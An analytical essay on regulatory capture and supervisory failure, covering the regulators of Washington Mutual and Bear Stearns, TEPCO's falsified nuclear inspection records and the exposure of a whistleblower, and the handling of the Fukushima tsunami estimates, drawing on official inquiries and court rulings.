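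In May 2008 the FDIC decided that WaMu deserved a 4 and needed another $5 billion in capital. The OTS objected that the FDIC's model used faulty assumptions. The FDIC could have recommended a formal order, waited 60 days and then taken the matter to its own board, where Reich had a seat, but it chose persuasion instead. On 11 August its regional office argued for a 4 in writing. On 8 September, when headquarters took up the argument, the OTS's chief operating officer replied that the regional offices had to finish their discussions first. Two days later the FDIC told WaMu's new chief executive directly that it intended to rate the bank a 4. The OTS gave way on 18 September.

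Depositors were already leaving, and they withdrew $16.7 billion in eight days. On 25 September the OTS closed WaMu, and JPMorgan Chase bought it for $1.89 billion at no cost to the insurance fund. Liquidating the bank could have cost about $41.5 billion, enough to empty the fund. WaMu still counted as well-capitalized on its last day, so it never faced the automatic restrictions that IndyMac had avoided by backdating a capital contribution.

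William Isaac, a former FDIC chairman, offered an innocent explanation for the dispute over the rating. He said a bank's main regulator wants to help it recover, while the insurer wants to deal with a failing bank early, before it loses value. That fits the summer of 2008, but it doesn't explain why the OTS kept loan files from the insurer in 2007, when WaMu was still profitable and officially sound.

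### A voluntary programme for investment banks

Investment banks had no charter to choose, and no agency had clear authority over their parent companies. The SEC supervised only the parts that traded securities for customers. American firms whose parent companies had no supervisor at home risked restrictions under European law. In 2004 the SEC offered to supervise the parent companies through its Consolidated Supervised Entities programme, and Bear Stearns, Goldman Sachs, Lehman Brothers, Merrill Lynch and Morgan Stanley joined.

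In exchange for accepting group-wide supervision, each firm could calculate the capital of its trading business using its own mathematical models instead of the SEC's standard formula. Each had to report its finances regularly, open the parent company's books to the SEC, and warn the agency if its capital ratio fell, or was about to fall, below 10%. The SEC also required each firm to hold a stock of cash and assets it could sell quickly. A team of three monitored each firm, mainly through meetings and the firm's own filings. The programme had about 25 staff.

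The SEC Office of Inspector General's *SEC's Oversight of Bear Stearns and Related Entities* (2008) is an audit of how the programme worked at Bear Stearns, the smallest of the five firms. In March 2008 Bear's lenders refused to renew its loans, and JPMorgan Chase bought it with support from the Federal Reserve. By its own figures, Bear had met the programme's capital and liquidity requirements throughout.

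Before Bear Stearns joined the SEC's supervision programme in 2005, SEC staff knew that its mortgage holdings had been growing for years and had exceeded its internal limits, but they did not ask the firm to reduce them. They also knew its borrowing was high, but the programme set no limit on leverage, and by the time Bear collapsed its assets were about 33 times its shareholders' equity. Staff knew too that Bear's risk managers lacked mortgage expertise and had not formally reviewed its mortgage models on time. Some of the risk managers sat at the same desk as the traders whose risks they were checking.

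The audit also shows how a firm can file every required figure without telling its supervisor much. Bear reported value at risk, an estimate of the most it was likely to lose over a given period. Albert Kyle, the finance professor who advised the auditors, concluded that its traders probably used different models to make decisions, and the audit found that Bear used these numbers more for regulatory reporting than for managing risk. The SEC also relied on a liquidity test that assumed a firm could always borrow against good collateral. Bear had built a 60-day test without that assumption, which was closer to what happened in 2008.

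The SEC also let the firms' internal auditors do checks that the programme's rule reserved for outside auditors, and it admitted four of the five firms before it had finished inspecting them. Under an older reporting scheme for 146 securities firms, nearly a third had not filed the required documents, and staff studied only six firms' filings in depth.

### The SEC's reply

SEC managers accepted 21 of the audit's 26 recommendations, but the division that ran the programme called the findings "fundamentally flawed". It said the auditors had not interviewed its senior managers or Bear's, and that Kyle had spent only three hours with its staff before writing. Much of the evidence came from staff notes that nobody had intended as final conclusions. The auditors said they had not shown that poor oversight caused the collapse.

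The division compared its rules to a levee. It said international standards called for eight feet and the SEC had built ten, but the surge was fifteen. Banks under other supervisors were also failing, so this is a fair reply to anyone who blames the SEC alone for Bear's collapse. But it does not excuse the approvals granted before inspections were complete, or the staff's failure to act on warnings they had recorded.

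The division also disputed a popular account that the 2004 rules had freed the firms from a strict limit on borrowing. Lee Pickard, a former head of the division, had written that the firms could previously borrow no more than 12 times their capital. The division replied that the large firms already used an alternative method, available since 1975, to which that limit did not apply.

Christopher Cox, the SEC's chairman, criticised the programme more harshly than his staff did, calling it fundamentally flawed because firms could leave whenever they liked, which weakened the SEC's authority over them. The SEC ended the programme in September 2008, the day after the date on the audit. American Banker's *SEC Ends Bank Program After Bear Stearns Report* quoted Cox as saying that "voluntary regulation does not work". By then Lehman was bankrupt, Bank of America had agreed to buy Merrill Lynch,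 and the two remaining firms were moving to Federal Reserve supervision.

### Capture or a shared mistake

The Regulatory Review's *Report on Financial Crisis Singles Out the Office of Thrift Supervision* summarised the Senate's findings on the OTS as a case of regulatory capture. The Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations reported that OTS officials saw thrifts as "constituents", and that Reich used the word to describe Killinger. Bean (2021), who worked on the inquiry, called its report the only bipartisan American analysis of the crisis.

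The better-known inquiry, by the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission that Congress set up in 2009, split along party lines. The commission's six Democratic appointees concluded in January 2011 that the crisis had been avoidable and that regulators had ample power but chose not to use it. They also blamed the financial industry for lobbying to weaken the rules. Three of the four Republican appointees, including the economist Douglas Holtz-Eakin, argued that failures peculiar to the United States could not be the main cause, because housing bubbles had also grown in European countries with different regulators. The fourth, Peter Wallison, blamed government policies that encouraged lending to riskier borrowers.

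The FDIC and SEC cases offer a rough test of the dissenters' argument. The FDIC had no reason to please WaMu and stood to pay if the bank failed, yet its examiners accepted the rating of 2. The SEC got its budget from Congress, not from fees the five firms could take elsewhere, and it still let Bear's mortgage holdings grow. FDIC examiners said nobody could have predicted how sharply house prices would fall, and SEC staff said much the same of the entire banking sector. A shared belief about housing explains these judgements better than fees do.

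Honest belief in WaMu's loans explains the OTS's other conduct less well. An agency that thought the loans were sound had little reason to keep the FDIC from seeing them. By August 2008, when the OTS agreed to drop the review of WaMu's board, it no longer held that belief and the bank was losing billions. Killinger's emails also supply some of the evidence of industry action that Carpenter and Moss require, though they show only that the bank asked for delay. The case for capture is therefore strong on access and enforcement but weak on the ratings before 2008.

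### What changed in 2010

The Dodd-Frank Act, which became law in July 2010, abolished the OTS. The Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations also noted a revised agreement between the agencies that strengthened the FDIC's ability to examine banks it did not supervise, and a new pricing system that charged riskier banks more for deposit insurance. These changes addressed two weaknesses that WaMu had exposed, since the FDIC had needed the OTS's consent to examine the bank and the OTS's rating to set its insurance premiums.

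Supervision of federal thrifts passed to the OCC, which Countrywide had left in 2007. The OCC is also funded mainly by fees from the banks it supervises, and banks can still choose between national and state charters. Dodd-Frank restricted switching by banks under a formal enforcement order or a memorandum of understanding on a significant supervisory matter, so a troubled bank cannot easily move to a more lenient agency. But the restriction applies only if the first supervisor has already taken one of those steps, and the OTS took neither over WaMu's lending until the month the bank closed.

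## Tokyo Electric's falsified inspection records and the informant whose name was passed on

Japanese power companies answered to the Ministry of International Trade and Industry (MITI), which both promoted nuclear power and inspected the reactors. Unlike American banks, they could not choose their supervisor. In July 2000 a former inspector reported to MITI in writing that Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO), the country's largest utility, had concealed cracks in a reactor at its Fukushima Daiichi plant. MITI passed his name to TEPCO that December. The public did not learn of the concealment until August 2002.

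### One ministry for promotion and safety

A safety division in MITI's energy agency oversaw the reactors until January 2001, when the government reorganised its ministries. MITI became the Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry (METI), and the division's work passed to a new Nuclear and Industrial Safety Agency (NISA) inside it. NISA still came under the energy agency, according to *Govt Agency Proposes "Defects Standards" and Citizens Against the Plan*, published by the Citizens' Nuclear Information Center (CNIC). CNIC is a Tokyo group critical of nuclear power, but the official inquiry into the 2011 Fukushima accident agreed with it on this point. The inquiry's chairman wrote in NAIIC's *The official report of The Fukushima Nuclear Accident Independent Investigation Commission* (2012) that Japan had entrusted regulation to "the same government bureaucracy responsible for its promotion".

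Outside the ministry, a Nuclear Safety Commission could make formal recommendations to it. The commission made its first in October 2002, according to the official chronology of the scandal in the Atomic Energy Commission's *東京電力（株）の点検作業不正記載について* (2002). (The Atomic Energy Commission advised the government on nuclear policy.)

Operators shut each reactor down about every 13 months for inspection. Government inspectors attended the most important tests, and operators checked other parts themselves. Hanaoka (2007) explained in *東電虚偽記載事件にみる原子力発電の社会的な受容* that the law did not oblige companies to report what these voluntary inspections found. The ministry later asked for the results but never made clear which flaws it wanted reported.

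### From the letter to the announcement

*Culture of complicity* (2011), among other press accounts, names the informant as Kei Sugaoka, a Japanese-American who had inspected reactors for General Electric (GE), a TEPCO contractor. In a letter that reached MITI on 3 July 2000, he wrote that he had been required to sign a report on a 1989 inspection of Fukushima Daiichi 1 that left out six cracks in the steam dryer, which removes water droplets from steam before it reaches the turbine. He thought the cracks were bad enough that the dryer needed replacing.

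The next day an official telephoned TEPCO. According to TEPCO, the official said the ministry had information that there were six cracks, not the two TEPCO had reported, that someone had made a videotape for the ministry, and that workers had installed the dryer the wrong way round. Even without a name, so much detail about one job in 1989 must have narrowed the list of possible sources.

TEPCO replied in writing a day later. Its surviving inspection report listed three cracks, and it said it had told the ministry about the two that mattered. It could not establish whether the videotape had existed, because the retention period for such records had expired. Ministry staff inspected the plant in September and did not find the alleged problems, according to The Japan Times' *Agency named Tepco informant* (2002); TEPCO had replaced the dryer in 1991.

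The chronology, together with TEPCO's *Outline of Related Events* and the newspaper's account of the December documents, gives this sequence for the rest:

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 13 November 2000 | Sugaoka sends a second report, about a wrench left in a reactor, and says the ministry may reveal his identity to those concerned. In August he had refused. |
| 25 December 2000 | The ministry sends TEPCO a written request, with documents that include his name and signature. |
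| 6 January 2001 | NISA takes over the case. |
| 6 June 2001 | NISA suggests that TEPCO ask GE about the dryer. |
| 11 October 2001 | NISA decides to ask GE itself. |
| 19 March 2002 | GE tells NISA that someone may have altered other inspection reports too. |
| May 2002 | TEPCO learns from GE of 24 more suspected cases and sets up an internal inquiry. |
| 29 August 2002 | NISA and TEPCO announce 29 suspected cases. |

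In June 2001 NISA was asking TEPCO, the company under suspicion, to question its own contractor, GE. GE told TEPCO that the man who had led the dryer work had left. NISA approached GE directly 15 months after the letter, and needed about five more months to learn that the problem went well beyond one dryer. At IndyMac too, the decisive record came from a firm the company had hired, its auditor.

### What TEPCO had hidden

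The 29 cases involved 13 reactors at TEPCO's three nuclear plants. TEPCO's inquiry found misconduct in 16 of the cases, and both TEPCO and NISA found no problem in the other 13. NISA thought TEPCO might have broken legal duties on technical standards or record-keeping in six of the 16. In another five, TEPCO might have failed to file reports called for by ministry guidance, or filed false ones.

The inquiry confirmed Sugaoka's main complaint. TEPCO had left cracks in the dryer out of its records, given the ministry a false date for their discovery and ordered GE staff to revise the inspection report. The inquiry could not confirm the complaint about the wrench.

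Nine of the 16 cases concerned the core shroud, a steel cylinder that directs the flow of water around the fuel. TEPCO's *Cases where inappropriate actions were identified* lists six reactors where the English version of an inspection report mentioned cracks, or signs of them, and the Japanese version did not. In 1993 staff at Fukushima Daiichi 1 fitted clamps over a crack in a pipe that sprays cooling water on the core, and painted the clamps black so that nobody would notice them.

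In 1998, before Sugaoka's letter, MITI received an anonymous tip about cracks in the shroud of Fukushima Daiichi 2 and sent inspectors, but TEPCO deceived them. Ahead of the records check, TEPCO asked for the cracks to be deleted from the English report so that it matched the Japanese one. Staff also used a metal plate to hide cracks at the base of the old shroud when the inspectors came to look at it.

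TEPCO continued to mislead its regulator while NISA looked into Sugaoka's letter. The company confirmed cracks in the shroud of Fukushima Daini 3 in May 2001 but told METI that it had found them on 6 July. In October 2001, the month NISA decided to contact GE, TEPCO sent METI reports on three other reactors that left out earlier signs of cracking.

On 2 September 2002 TEPCO announced the resignations of its chairman, its president, the executive vice-president for nuclear power and two advisers, both former presidents. It disciplined 35 other people. The chairman stayed on as an adviser, according to TEPCO (2002). NISA did not seek prosecution, because TEPCO had since repaired or replaced the shrouds and NISA could not prove a clear breach of the law.

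A worse case emerged that October. During government inspections of Fukushima Daiichi 1 in 1991 and 1992, staff had pumped compressed air into the containment to make its leak rate look lower. The containment is the sealed structure meant to hold in radioactive material after an accident. Nuclear Engineering International cited reports that the true rate was about 2% a day and that the added air cut the measured rate to 0.12%. The plant's safety rules allowed 0.5%. The government announced a one-year shutdown of the reactor. By 15 April 2003 all 17 of TEPCO's reactors were off for inspection and maintenance, according to CNIC's *All 17 of TEPCO's units shut down*, and local governors were slow to agree to restarts. TEPCO had to ask customers to save electricity that summer.

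### What the officials did with the name

On the day of the announcement, NISA said the two-year delay occurred because it had needed time to protect the informant and had not been sure it had the right to investigate, NIRS reported. Two weeks later, The Japan Times reported that officials had given his name to TEPCO, contrary to government policy on protecting informants. The documents they sent TEPCO included notes of his conversations with the ministry.

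METI's own review panel called it "extremely inappropriate" to have given TEPCO Sugaoka's name, which the inquiry did not need, along with private information about him. In partial defence, the official chronology records that Sugaoka had agreed six weeks earlier that the ministry could identify him to "those concerned". If that phrase included TEPCO, "leak" is too strong a word, but the panel did not accept the defence. It also found that officials should have contacted him directly at an early stage and used their legal power to demand reports from TEPCO sooner. METI disciplined six officials, including the head of NISA. CNIC complained that the panel had avoided the question of who was personally responsible.

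The evidence that capture explains the ministry's delay is stronger than the evidence that it explains the disclosure of the informant's name. TEPCO had deceived the ministry about the cracks for years, but from July 2000 the ministry had an insider's account and mostly responded by asking TEPCO whether it was true. Publicity also threatened TEPCO's plan to start using plutonium-based fuel at Fukushima, which the governor opposed and the company abandoned when the scandal broke. Neither the chronology nor TEPCO's timeline suggests that the company asked who the informant was. The Japan Times reported that at least 87% of executives at TEPCO and eight other utilities had donated to the ruling party's fundraising arm in 2001, but this does little to explain why particular officials mailed a signed letter.

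Sugaoka already had legal protection on paper. In September 1999 workers at a fuel plant in Tokaimura accidentally set off a nuclear chain reaction, and two of them died. That December parliament added a clause to the reactor law that let workers report violations to the minister and barred employers from punishing them for doing so. Nuclear Engineering International described Sugaoka's letter as the first report under the new law. Yet according to CNIC the clause covered a company's own employees, and NISA discussed with TEPCO, the company he had accused, whether a contractor's worker qualified. Sugaoka had already lost his job for another reason, so his case did not test the ban on retaliation. An inspector still working for GE would have been in a much worse position, because an important customer of his employer would have known his name.

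A ban on retaliation restrains an employer that knows who reported it. Whether the employer finds out depends on the first official to handle the report, and in 2000 that official worked for a ministry that wanted TEPCO's reactors to run. *規制システムと企業コンプライアンス活動との協働*, a Japanese law article by Tanabe, notes that in December 2002 parliament allowed nuclear workers to report to the Nuclear Safety Commission as well. METI's panel proposed a committee of outside experts to oversee how NISA handled reports. Both changes would make reports harder to neglect. Neither could undo the disclosure of a name, but the first would have let an informant avoid the ministry altogether. In 2004 Japan also passed a general Whistleblower Protection Act, which took effect in 2006.

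Tanabe compared Japan's arrangements with those of the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which regulates nuclear power but does not promote it. The commission does not usually tell a company who complained. It refers only about 15% of complaints to the company to investigate and checks the rest itself, mostly through its ordinary inspections. In 2004 it finished 93% of technical checks within 150 days. Working that quickly requires enough staff as well as independence. The commission's technical staff spent 56,749 hours on complaints in 2000, and an independent Japanese regulator without such staff might still have had to ask TEPCO about them.

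### Cracks that the law did not allow

TEPCO and NISA both said the cracks had posed no immediate danger. Shroud cracks were common abroad, and regulators there sometimes let a reactor run with minor ones. Japan's technical standard required equipment to stay as good as new, so even a harmless crack could mean stopping the reactor for repairs. Someone at a public meeting in November 2002 put the cost of a shutdown at 100 million yen a day, according to the Atomic Energy Commission's *「市民参加懇談会ｉｎ東京」（第２回）の概要* (2002). TEPCO's inquiry found that maintenance staff cared most about finishing inspections on schedule and had come to believe they did not have to report a flaw if it was safe.

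Specialists had known for years that the standard was unrealistic. Haruki Madarame, an engineering professor who chaired a government panel on inspections, said that a ban on all damage encouraged staff to decide for themselves what counted as damage. The ministry kept the rule because it feared an outcry if it proposed letting reactors run with defects. Hanaoka blames this inaction for much of the concealment. It explains the shroud cases but not the leak test, which staff cheated on even though its numerical limit allowed some leakage.

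Rules that took effect in October 2003 reduced the incentive to hide minor cracks by letting a company keep a reactor running with one if it evaluated the crack and showed that the reactor was still safe. The voluntary inspections became compulsory, companies had to keep records of them, and a new public body reviewed how companies carried them out. Government inspectors could visit unannounced, and penalties for falsification rose. CNIC objected that reactors could now run with a crack halfway round the shroud, and that companies did not have to submit their inspection records to the government.

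### What the first clean-up missed

In 2002 the government ordered every nuclear operator to check its past records. Four years later TEPCO admitted that someone had put a false correction into the computer that recorded seawater temperatures at Fukushima Daiichi 1, and the minister ordered it to look for similar cases (TEPCO, *当社発電設備に関し、電気事業法及び核原料物質、核燃料物質及び原子炉の規制*, 2007). In January 2007 it reported nearly 200 falsifications at its three nuclear plants between 1977 and 2002, according to Dawn's *Japan firm admits it falsified data at N-plants*. The three-year limit on prosecution had passed. TEPCO had to explain why the 2002 check had missed them in a section of its follow-up report, *検査データの改ざんに係る追加の報告徴収についての報告* (2007).

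Other utilities searched their records too, and some of what they found was far more serious than a cracked shroud. In June 1999 a reactor at Hokuriku Electric's Shika plant had accidentally gone critical, starting a chain reaction when it should have been shut down. According to Japan Press Weekly, the company hid the accident because it feared delaying construction of a second reactor, due to begin two months later. The Tokaimura accident happened three months after Shika, and parliament then wrote the informant clause without knowing about Shika. At Fukushima Daiichi, operators had rewritten a logbook to conceal a similar event in 1978.

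In April 2007 NISA concluded from these disclosures that its inspection system was working, because companies had reported no unlawful falsification since the new rules began. The Atomic Energy Commission's *Toward Recovery of the Public's Confidence in Efforts to Assure the Safety* (2007) endorsed NISA's plans. The reforms may well have helped, since companies had less to hide and would have had more to fear if caught. But the evidence came from the companies' own searches, and TEPCO's search in 2002 had missed nearly 200 cases. TEPCO had also listed the compulsory company inspections, which began only in October 2003, among those that used the seawater reading, so the false correction may have continued under the new system. The parliamentary inquiry found that by April 2007 NISA and TEPCO also knew that a tsunami reaching the level of the site could cut off all power at Fukushima Daiichi.

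## The tsunami estimates at Fukushima Daiichi, 2002 to 2011

On 11 March 2011 a magnitude 9 earthquake cut off outside power to TEPCO's Fukushima Daiichi plant. About 50 minutes later a tsunami flooded the emergency generators. Three reactor cores melted, and about 150,000 people had to leave their homes. The water rose to about 14 metres on a site that stands 10 metres above the sea. TEPCO had prepared for a wave of about 6 metres, although its own engineers had obtained an estimate of 15.7 metres in 2008. NISA, the nuclear regulator inside the trade ministry, saw that estimate four days before the tsunami.

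The cracks that TEPCO hid until 2002 were recorded in its inspection files. A tsunami estimate, by contrast, is a judgement about something that may never happen, so a company can delay reporting it or acting on it by asking for more research.

### What TEPCO and NISA knew

| Date | Warning | Who had it | What NISA could have required |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2002 | A magnitude 8 earthquake could raise a tsunami anywhere along the Japan Trench, including off Fukushima | Everyone, because the government published it | A calculation of the wave at each plant |
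| August 2006 | A 14-metre wave could flood the turbine buildings and cut power | NISA and several utilities | Protection for the power equipment |
| Spring 2008 | A wave of up to 15.7 metres could hit Fukushima Daiichi | TEPCO's engineers and nuclear managers | The result, as part of a review it had already ordered |
| August to September 2009 | Research on a great tsunami in the ninth century | TEPCO and NISA | Interim protection, and a firm date for the overdue review |
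| 7 March 2011 | The 15.7-metre figure | TEPCO and NISA | Very little in four days |

TEPCO had a lower estimate before the first of these warnings. In February 2002 the Japan Society of Civil Engineers published a method for estimating tsunami heights that assumed no major tsunami earthquake off the coast of Fukushima Prefecture. TEPCO settled on design heights of 5.4 to 6.1 metres and said it had taken the necessary measures. NAIIC, the commission Japan's parliament set up after the accident, found that power companies had been improperly involved in deciding the method. NISA accepted the method as a standard without examining whether it was valid.

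The July forecast, from the government's Headquarters for Earthquake Research Promotion, concerned tsunami earthquakes, which raise much bigger waves than their shaking would suggest. Historical records included none off Fukushima, but Kunihiko Shimazaki, a seismologist who supported the forecast, argued that the records covered too short a period to rule one out.

Other parts of the government were less sure. According to *Items to be Considered in Terms of Prevention of Accidents*, the Cabinet Secretariat's chapter of the government inquiry's final report, the forecasters added a caveat to their preface at the Cabinet Office's request, advising readers to keep the limits of the data firmly in mind when planning for disasters. A government panel on trench earthquakes then met 17 times between 2003 and 2006 and left the type of earthquake they had forecast out of its planning. TEPCO could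 therefore point out that official bodies disagreed about how seriously to take the danger.

The 2006 warning followed the Indian Ocean tsunami of December 2004, which prompted NISA and several utilities to hold a joint study session. A paper from August 2006 recorded that a 14-metre wave could send seawater into Fukushima Daiichi's turbine buildings and disable the power equipment. Kyodo's *NISA, Tepco knew in '06 of Fukushima tsunami threat* (2012) reported that NISA officials admitted six years later that they had not checked whether the utilities passed this on to their own staff. NAIIC found that NISA had told the public nothing about its evaluations or its instructions to reconsider the plant's tsunami defences, and had kept no records of them.

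The study session showed that a flood above ground level would disable several safeguards at once. It did not estimate how likely such a flood was, so it did not prove that anyone should have expected one. Even without that estimate, NISA could have required, for example, watertight doors or a power source on higher ground, which would probably have cost far less than a seawall.

In September 2006 NISA ordered a wider review, telling every operator to check its existing reactors against a new earthquake guideline. The guideline also covered tsunamis that could reasonably be expected, at very low probability, during a plant's life. TEPCO filed an interim report on one Fukushima Daiichi reactor in March 2008 and others in June 2009. These reports covered only earthquakes, and only the reactor buildings and a few important pieces of equipment. TEPCO (2011) noted in a timeline that it had left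 tsunamis for the final report. That report was due in June 2009, but NAIIC found that TEPCO had moved its own deadline to January 2016 without telling anyone outside the company, and that NISA had failed to supervise its progress.

### The calculation of 2008

A group of civil engineers at TEPCO handled the tsunami part of the review. Okuyama (2026), in *TEPCO and its governance*, reconstructed what happened to their work from court testimony and prosecutors' files. Around December 2007 the group decided to adopt the 2002 forecast. In spring 2008 a TEPCO subsidiary calculated for them a wave height of up to 15.7 metres. The engineers began to study an offshore breakwater and a seawall on the site.

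Their managers disliked the number. Kazuhiko Yamashita, second in command of the nuclear asset management department, told prosecutors that he had felt "a strong sense of discomfort" with it and thought building for such a wave was unrealistic. The department's head, Masao Yoshida, who was running the plant when the tsunami hit, later told government investigators that academics could call such a wave possible as much as they liked, but that this was no basis for a design.

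On 31 July 2008 Sakae Muto, the deputy head of TEPCO's nuclear division, decided to ask the Society of Civil Engineers to study the 2002 forecast and to keep the old design height until the society reported. Makoto Takao, who managed the group, testified that he "lost heart". His superior, Toshiaki Sakai, regarded the decision as buying time. Another engineer, Toshimichi Kaneto, knew of no technical grounds for overturning the forecast, so he expected the society to confirm that a large wave was possible. He assumed that TEPCO would build defences a little late. In 2009 the group proposed a team drawn from several sections to prepare the defences, but managers turned that down too.

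The referral may have been made in good faith. The government's inquiry found that the society was already developing a method that gave weight both to the view that a tsunami earthquake could happen anywhere along the trench and to the view that it could happen only in particular places. But TEPCO had also used the society's earlier work to put the chance of a wave higher than its design height at roughly 1 in 10,000 a year, and had concluded that the risk was not high. NAIIC thought the calculation biased. TEPCO and NISA both knew that a wave above the society's estimate could disable the seawater pumps and damage the cores, so even if the figure was right, the chance of such a wave was uncomfortably close to the chance of an accident.

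TEPCO described the 2008 results as trial calculations and did not include them in its interim reports to NISA. In June 2009 Yukinobu Okamura, a government scientist, publicly asked a panel on nuclear regulation why its review ignored the evidence of the ninth-century Jogan tsunami, and called the omission unacceptable. TEPCO explained the Jogan tsunami to NISA that August and September, and surveyed tsunami sediment from November 2009 to March 2010. In January 2011 it reported finding no Jogan deposits in southern Fukushima Prefecture, according to a TEPCO timeline in Nuclear Engineering International.

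Masaru Kobayashi, who headed NISA's earthquake-safety section, called the meeting of 7 March 2011 because he had heard about the Jogan research. In an Associated Press story in Lincoln Daily News (2012), he describes a polite, perfunctory meeting of 30 to 40 minutes at which TEPCO presented a document with three diagrams. Kobayashi said he had never seen the estimates before and had told TEPCO that it needed to act quickly if they were right. TEPCO's spokeswoman said that the government had not ordered any immediate action and that the findings were not conclusive.

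Both statements can be true, in which case TEPCO and NISA share the blame for the delay. From 2008 TEPCO had a tsunami estimate that NISA had good reason to want, and did not volunteer it. NISA had ordered the review that should have produced that estimate, let the deadline pass, and did not ask for a provisional answer. The details of what TEPCO's engineers had recommended became public much later, between 2017 and 2019, when the engineers testified in open court. Prosecutors knew those details by 2013, but none of the inquiries that reported in the first years after the accident had described them.

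### How the companies steered their regulator

NAIIC charged more broadly that the regulators and the power companies had reversed roles. A press account of its report, *TEPCO, NISA's dilly-dallying caused 'man-made disaster'*, quotes the commission as saying that the regulators had become a "slave" of the power companies. The best evidence for this comes from rules about accidents in general, especially station blackout, the loss of all alternating-current power at a plant.

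Other countries had tightened their rules on blackouts, and Japanese regulators discussed doing the same. They then told the operators that they did not need to prepare for a long blackout, because it was improbable and other measures were in place. After deciding this, the regulators asked the operators to write the report justifying it. The operators had in effect supplied the reasons for a rule that suited them, and the published rule did not disclose this. NISA ignored several requests for the documents, and NAIIC got them only by using its legal power to demand them.

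Severe accidents, meaning those bad enough to damage a reactor core, remained outside binding regulation. In 1991 a panel of the Nuclear Safety Commission, the government's advisory body, said that operators should plan for them using their own technical competence and that the authorities should not regulate the details. The companies planned for equipment failures and operators' mistakes but not for earthquakes or tsunamis. Some of the emergency equipment they installed was weaker than the equipment for normal operation, though it had to work in worse conditions. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, US regulators ordered American plants to prepare to lose large parts of a site. NAIIC thought that the Fukushima accident might have been preventable if NISA had passed those measures on and TEPCO had adopted them.

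In 2010 regulators began moving towards compulsory rules on severe accidents. The power companies opposed them through their lobby, the Federation of Electric Power Companies. NAIIC identified two motives. New rules might require expensive changes to running reactors, and an admission that the old rules were inadequate might help people who were suing to close plants. TEPCO's own list of risks covered lost public trust and lower operating rates but left out severe accidents, because the company regarded safety as the responsibility of the department that ran the plants.

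NISA handled the earthquake review in much the same way. It knew that the reactors needed reinforcing to meet the new guideline but told the companies to act "autonomously". By March 2011 TEPCO had done none of this reinforcement on Units 1 to 3.

NAIIC called this relationship "a typical example of 'regulatory capture'" and attributed the capture to the regulators' lack of expertise, although Brookings' *Preventing nuclear meltdown* treats poor expertise and capture as separate kinds of failure. Carpenter and Moss would ask for evidence that the industry acted to shift policy. That evidence is good for blackouts and severe accidents, where the companies wrote the justification for one rule and lobbied to slow another. It is weaker for the tsunami. NISA's tolerance of missed deadlines fits capture, but NISA could not have yielded to the industry on the 15.7-metre figure before 7 March 2011,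 because TEPCO had not shared it.

### The other inquiries

The cabinet, a private foundation and TEPCO also commissioned inquiries. *Lessons From Fukushima* (2013) compared the four reports and concluded that, despite traces of bias and much mutual suspicion, they broadly agreed on the fundamental problems. The reports differ mostly on how much anyone could have known. PBS's *Yotaro Hatamura*, an interview with the chairman of the cabinet's inquiry, notes that the inquiry's interim report found that the tsunami risk had been underestimated for years.

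The government's inquiry also gave the best defence of the people who had underestimated the tsunami. The seismologists it interviewed had not expected a magnitude 9 earthquake along the Japan Trench and were divided about the 2002 forecast. Nobody had imagined the combination that seems to have occurred in 2011, when two kinds of tsunami earthquake struck together. Even Shimazaki later withdrew part of his theory. These findings suggest that the size of the actual wave was hard to foresee, but a wave of the kind forecast in 2002 would still have exceeded the height of the site by more than 5 metres.

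NAIIC was probably wrong about one technical point. It argued that the earthquake might have damaged equipment at Unit 1, including one of the emergency power systems, before the tsunami arrived. The Nuclear Regulation Authority, which replaced NISA, later compared when that power system lost voltage with when water reached the turbine building, and concluded that the tsunami had caused the failure. The correction does not affect what NAIIC found in the regulators' files.

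Foreign experts reached similar conclusions but said less about collusion. Within three months of the accident, a United Nations team concluded that Japan had underestimated the tsunami hazard at several sites (Los Angeles Times, *Japan underestimated tsunami threat at Fukushima, U.N. experts say*, 2011). In its full report in 2015, the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) blamed a widespread belief that Japanese plants were so safe that such an accident was unthinkable. It found that operators held this belief and regulators did not challenge it. It also criticised the division of responsibility among several Japanese bodies, and noted that TEPCO took no additional precautions while it studied the higher estimates. The Carnegie Endowment (2012) called the accident preventable because TEPCO and NISA had not followed international best practice. On these accounts, a complacent regulator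 would have been enough to explain the failure, even if the industry had not captured it.

### "Made in Japan"

The most disputed part of the commission's report is the preface by its chairman, Kiyoshi Kurokawa. It described the accident as a disaster "Made in Japan" and traced it to national habits such as "reflexive obedience" and a reluctance to question authority. Scientific American called the preface "curiously abstract". *Lessons From Fukushima* noted that the Japanese version is vaguer and does not directly blame culture. It left the preface out of its comparison because it might not represent the whole commission. Some people in the industry agreed with Kurokawa. Kitamura, who worked for the Japan Nuclear Safety Institute, did so in *What is the Background of Fukushima Daiichi Accident?*

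The trial evidence does not fit the cultural explanation well. TEPCO's civil engineers questioned the official design height, proposed to replace it, and made a new proposal a year after a senior executive had stopped them, but their superiors had the authority to refuse. Most of what Kurokawa thought was Japanese also appears in American cases. FAA managers sided with Boeing over their own specialists, and the Office of Thrift Supervision accepted Washington Mutual's promises year after year. Kurokawa's explanation also leaves reformers with little to do, whereas a parliament can change a ministry that both promotes and inspects an industry.

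### The courts

Thousands of evacuees sued the state as well as TEPCO, arguing that the trade minister should have used legal powers to make the company protect the plant. On 17 June 2022 the Supreme Court ruled against them by three to one. The majority reasoned that if the minister had issued an order based on the 2002 forecast, TEPCO would have built a seawall against the wave it calculated in 2008, which would have struck mainly from the south-east. The real wave was much larger and also came over the eastern side of the site, so the majority thought the plant would probably have flooded anyway. It did not decide whether the state should have foreseen a tsunami.

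Justice Mamoru Miura dissented, arguing that the state should have acted on the forecast and that TEPCO could have made its buildings watertight as well as building a wall. The disagreement is about what "protection" would have meant in 2008. The majority's answer is plausible if an order would have produced only a wall. It is less convincing in light of the 2006 study session, which was about what would happen to the power equipment once water was inside.

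Prosecutors declined to bring criminal charges, but a citizens' panel with the power to compel an indictment overruled them, and three former executives went on trial: Muto, Ichiro Takekuro and the former chairman, Tsunehisa Katsumata. The Tokyo District Court acquitted them in September 2019, and the High Court upheld the verdict in January 2023. Katsumata died in 2024, and the Supreme Court made the other two acquittals final in March 2025. The courts did not find the forecast reliable enough to make the executives criminally responsible for failing to shut down the plant.

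In a separate shareholder suit, the Tokyo District Court ordered four former executives in July 2022 to pay TEPCO about 13 trillion yen. The High Court overturned that judgment in June 2025.

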